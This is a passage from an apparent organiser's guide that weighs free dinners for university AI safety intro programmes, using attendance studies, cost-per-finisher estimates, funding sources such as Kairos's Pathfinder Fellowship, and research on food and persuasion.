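*If you feed them, they will come* (Segovis, Mueller and colleagues, 2007) studied medical grand rounds at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which are weekly one-hour noon lectures on advances in medicine for doctors, trainees and students. In June 2003 the organisers began giving everyone a sandwich, a piece of fruit and a drink. The researchers compared head counts from 29 lectures before the change with counts from the same 29 calendar weeks after it.

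| Place | Average attendance before | Average attendance with free food | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main auditorium | 160.0 | 208.6 | 30 per cent |
| Room with a video link | 24.0 | 46.2 | 93 per cent |
| Both | 184.1 | 254.8 | 38 per cent |

The department grew by 6 per cent over the same period. If attendance had grown at that rate without free food, it would have reached about 195, and free food would account for a rise of at most 31 per cent. People could already buy food near both rooms before the change, so having food nearby had not been enough to raise attendance to the later level.

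The study had no comparison group, so Segovis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the later lectures were better, although the time of day, the day of the week and the advertising stayed the same. They also counted attendees without recording names. The same doctors may have come more often, or new people may have come once for the food. Organisers of an intro programme would much prefer the first result.

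Just under half of the 943 people invited to take a survey after the study replied, and 54 per cent of respondents said they had attended more often because of the food. Over 70 per cent of trainees, who are closer to students in age and income than faculty are, said they would attend less if the free food stopped, compared with 44 per cent of faculty.

These results support the view that food makes a mealtime session practical. They are weaker evidence that dinner keeps people in an eight-week programme, because someone who skips one lecture can easily follow the next, but a participant who misses two weeks of a course may give up. Segovis and colleagues also cite a 1995 study by Jaan Sidorov of journal clubs for trainee doctors, which are closer to reading groups. The study found an association between free food and successful, well-attended clubs, but well-run clubs may be more likely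 to arrange lunch.

#### Eating together

Shared food may also help people cooperate. In 2019 Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach published experiments in which pairs of strangers ate crisps and salsa, then negotiated a wage, one as a manager and the other as a union representative. Pairs who shared bowls reached a deal after about nine days of a simulated strike, compared with about 13 for pairs who had separate bowls.

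Everyone in that experiment ate, so it tested the effect of sharing a dish rather than of having a meal. It gives a small reason to put pizzas in the middle of the table instead of handing out individual boxes. The experiment was too short to show whether people who share a pizza in week one are more willing to admit confusion in week three.

### What dinner costs

Lucy and Josh paid CAD 10 to 13 per person for fairly basic meals, and food took up most of their budget. At the same prices, feeding four cohorts of seven participants weekly for eight weeks would cost CAD 2,240 to 2,912 for 224 meals, assuming full attendance, or CAD 2,576 at the midpoint of CAD 11.50 per meal. Feeding four facilitators would add CAD 368 at the midpoint price.

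The next table leaves out the facilitators. It shows three guesses at how many more participants would finish the programme with dinner, if 60 per cent would finish without it. Nobody has measured any of these figures.

| Assumed effect of dinner | Finishers out of 28 | Food cost per finisher | Food cost per extra finisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: 60 per cent finish | 16.8 | CAD 153 | No extra finishers |
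| Small: 65 per cent finish | 18.2 | CAD 142 | CAD 1,840 |
| Large: 75 per cent finish | 21 | CAD 123 | CAD 613 |

The cost per finisher is misleading because it changes little whether dinner works well or not at all. The last column is more useful for deciding whether to buy dinner. Its figures are much higher because the organiser also feeds everyone who would have stayed anyway. The same was true at the Mayo Clinic, where food cost about $60,000 a year. Assuming 50 lectures a year, that is roughly $5 per attendee but about $17 per additional attendee.

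Even if dinner has the large effect, a fifth cohort of seven without dinner would add as many finishers for less money (7 × 0.6 = 4.2). UBC turned away 26 applicants in its first term, so it could have filled another group, but it would have needed another room and another facilitator, and facilitators were scarce. An organiser who has money but few facilitators should probably buy dinner, while one with several keen facilitators and a small budget should open another cohort and serve snacks.

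The actual bill should be lower than CAD 2,576, but only if the organiser reduces the order each week as people leave. If attendance falls steadily from 28 to 21, the group eats 196 meals and spends CAD 2,254.

### Who pays

UBC's money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. It listed food among the expenses it covered for university groups and said requests commonly ranged from $2,000 to $10,000 a year. At an exchange rate of CAD 1.40 to the US dollar, the programme above would cost about US$1,840 per term, or nearly $3,700 for two terms.

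Open Philanthropy has since closed that programme and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos, a non-profit that trains and supports people entering the field. According to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, each group in the fellowship gets $500 to start with. The organisers then draft a longer-term budget with a mentor. Most groups spend the money through a card with a spending limit, so organisers don't have to receive grants in their own bank accounts. At the same exchange rate, $500 buys about 60 meals at UBC's price, enough for 28 people to have one dinner a week for two weeks.

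Pathfinder explicitly covers pizza, and Ogar (2026) listed the same terms this July in *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students*. Kairos gave 28 July as the autumn deadline in *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026). Experienced organisers who don't need a mentor can apply for a separate grant at any time. For spring 2026, Kairos listed food for meetings among the activities applicants could select in *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, and asked them to upload a semester budget.

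Universities may also pay, but often with conditions. The University of Georgia Student Affairs *Food Purchase Policy* limits what people can spend on a meal. Anyone who goes over the limit has to justify it and may have to pay the difference. The policy covers all money held in university accounts, so an outside grant paid into one would presumably fall under the same limit. An organiser should check the rules before ordering food.

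Kairos could also test whether free dinners improve retention by offering dinner money to a random half of willing groups, giving the other half a snack budget, and counting who is still attending in the last week. Detecting a rise in retention from 60 to 75 per cent would take about 150 participants with dinner and 150 without, and more if friends in the same cohort tend to leave together. No single group is large enough, but Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder now supports more than 100 organisers a semester.

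### Objections to free food

Some people will come only for the food. This is a bigger problem for a drop-in talk, where they can take food and leave, than for an intro programme. The application form, hour of silent reading and hour of discussion put off people who only want a CAD 11.50 meal. Some who come for the food may get interested in the subject. If others don't, and they make the discussion worse, the organiser can deal with their behaviour and keep providing meals.

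Relying on an outside funder is a more serious risk. Kairos has raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so the money for many groups' dinners still comes from the same funder. If that funding stops, attendance could fall lower than if people had never expected dinner. The Mayo Clinic survey hints at this, although people do not always predict their own behaviour well. Lucy and Josh recommend budgeting by programme instead of by month, which lets an organiser make sure there is enough money for all eight weeks before advertising dinner.

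#### The 2022 argument about spending

Free food can also look lavish. In April 2022, when effective altruism had unusually generous donors, George Rosenfeld argued on the movement's online forum that spending so freely was becoming a problem. He worried that it would put off outsiders, since the movement was known for spending carefully, and that people who enjoyed the benefits would find it harder to think critically about the movement. A month later, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, accepted that extravagance could do harm, but warned that excessive caution would also do harm if useful projects went unfunded.

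The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, wiping out the fortune of one of effective altruism's largest donors. The movement's conference organisers later warned that they would probably have to stop providing three meals a day.

A newcomer may reasonably wonder why a foundation is buying dinner for students, even though pizza is much more modest than free flights and conference catering, and an alignment group isn't usually asking students to give their money away. The facilitator should say who pays and why. Lucy and Josh kept their meals basic partly to stay close to what other UBC clubs did, which seems a sensible rule elsewhere too.

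#### Food and persuasion

Rosenfeld's worry about critical thinking has some experimental support. In 1965 Irving Janis, Donald Kaye and Paul Kirschner published two experiments in which students read four persuasive messages, and randomly chosen students got peanuts and a soft drink while they read. Those who ate tended to change their opinions more, even though the person who gave them the food had not written or endorsed the messages.

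In a follow-up that year, James Dabbs and Janis found that the snack mattered mainly when the person providing it said he agreed with the messages. They concluded that eating makes people more compliant towards whoever fed them, but that this fades soon after the food is gone.

An intro programme with in-session reading closely resembles this set-up. Participants may eat while reading an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the facilitator who ordered the food usually agrees with the argument. The meal could add to the pressure that a one-sided reading list already puts on participants to reach one conclusion.

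Free meals probably have little effect on participants' opinions over a whole programme. Participants have a week between sessions to reconsider, and food should make a sceptic's text more persuasive too. The experiments on this effect are also 60 years old and measured opinions straight after a single sitting. Still, precautions take little effort. People can finish eating before they start to read, and the organiser can serve the same dinner in the week on objections. Surveys about beliefs or careers are better sent the next day than during the meal.

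Asking participants whether the food influenced them won't settle the question. At the Mayo Clinic, drug companies and other firms helped pay for the lunches, and 82 per cent of respondents disagreed that this gave the industry influence over the lectures. Segovis and colleagues warned that such answers may be biased, because an earlier study found that doctors at industry-supported events were less likely to report bias than doctors at other events.

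### Cheaper meals and dietary needs

If participants are free then, the cheapest option is to meet when people aren't hungry, such as from 3 to 5 pm, and provide only water and a few snacks. For a session at mealtime, *Meetup Tip*, a guide to food at informal gatherings, suggests about one pizza for every four people, so a cohort of seven and its facilitator would need two. If a pizza costs CAD 20, that is CAD 5 per person, less than half what UBC paid.

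Groceries cost roughly a quarter to a half as much as delivered food, according to the same guide. Buying them would cut the CAD 2,576 budget to between CAD 644 and CAD 1,288, but somebody has to shop, carry the food and clean up every week. Participants can share the work. On the Berkeley group's retreat, three people cooked each main meal and two cleaned up. A potluck is cheaper still, but it gives people something to prepare in a programme that may have promised no homework, so it is probably best kept for the final session.

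The application form should ask about allergies and other dietary needs, because participants who can't eat the dinner don't benefit from it. *Meetup Tip* notes that vegetarians and vegans are unusually common among effective altruists, who make up part of the audience for many alignment groups. Some participants will need halal or kosher food. Those fasting for Ramadan, which falls in February and March in 2027, can't eat until sunset, so the organiser can save them a portion.

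Labels should name each dish and any common allergens. Nuts should go on a separate table, or be left out if someone has a severe allergy. Fruit and vegetables suit nearly everyone. The guide also recommends ordering enough food for two people per teenager, which is relevant for first-year students.
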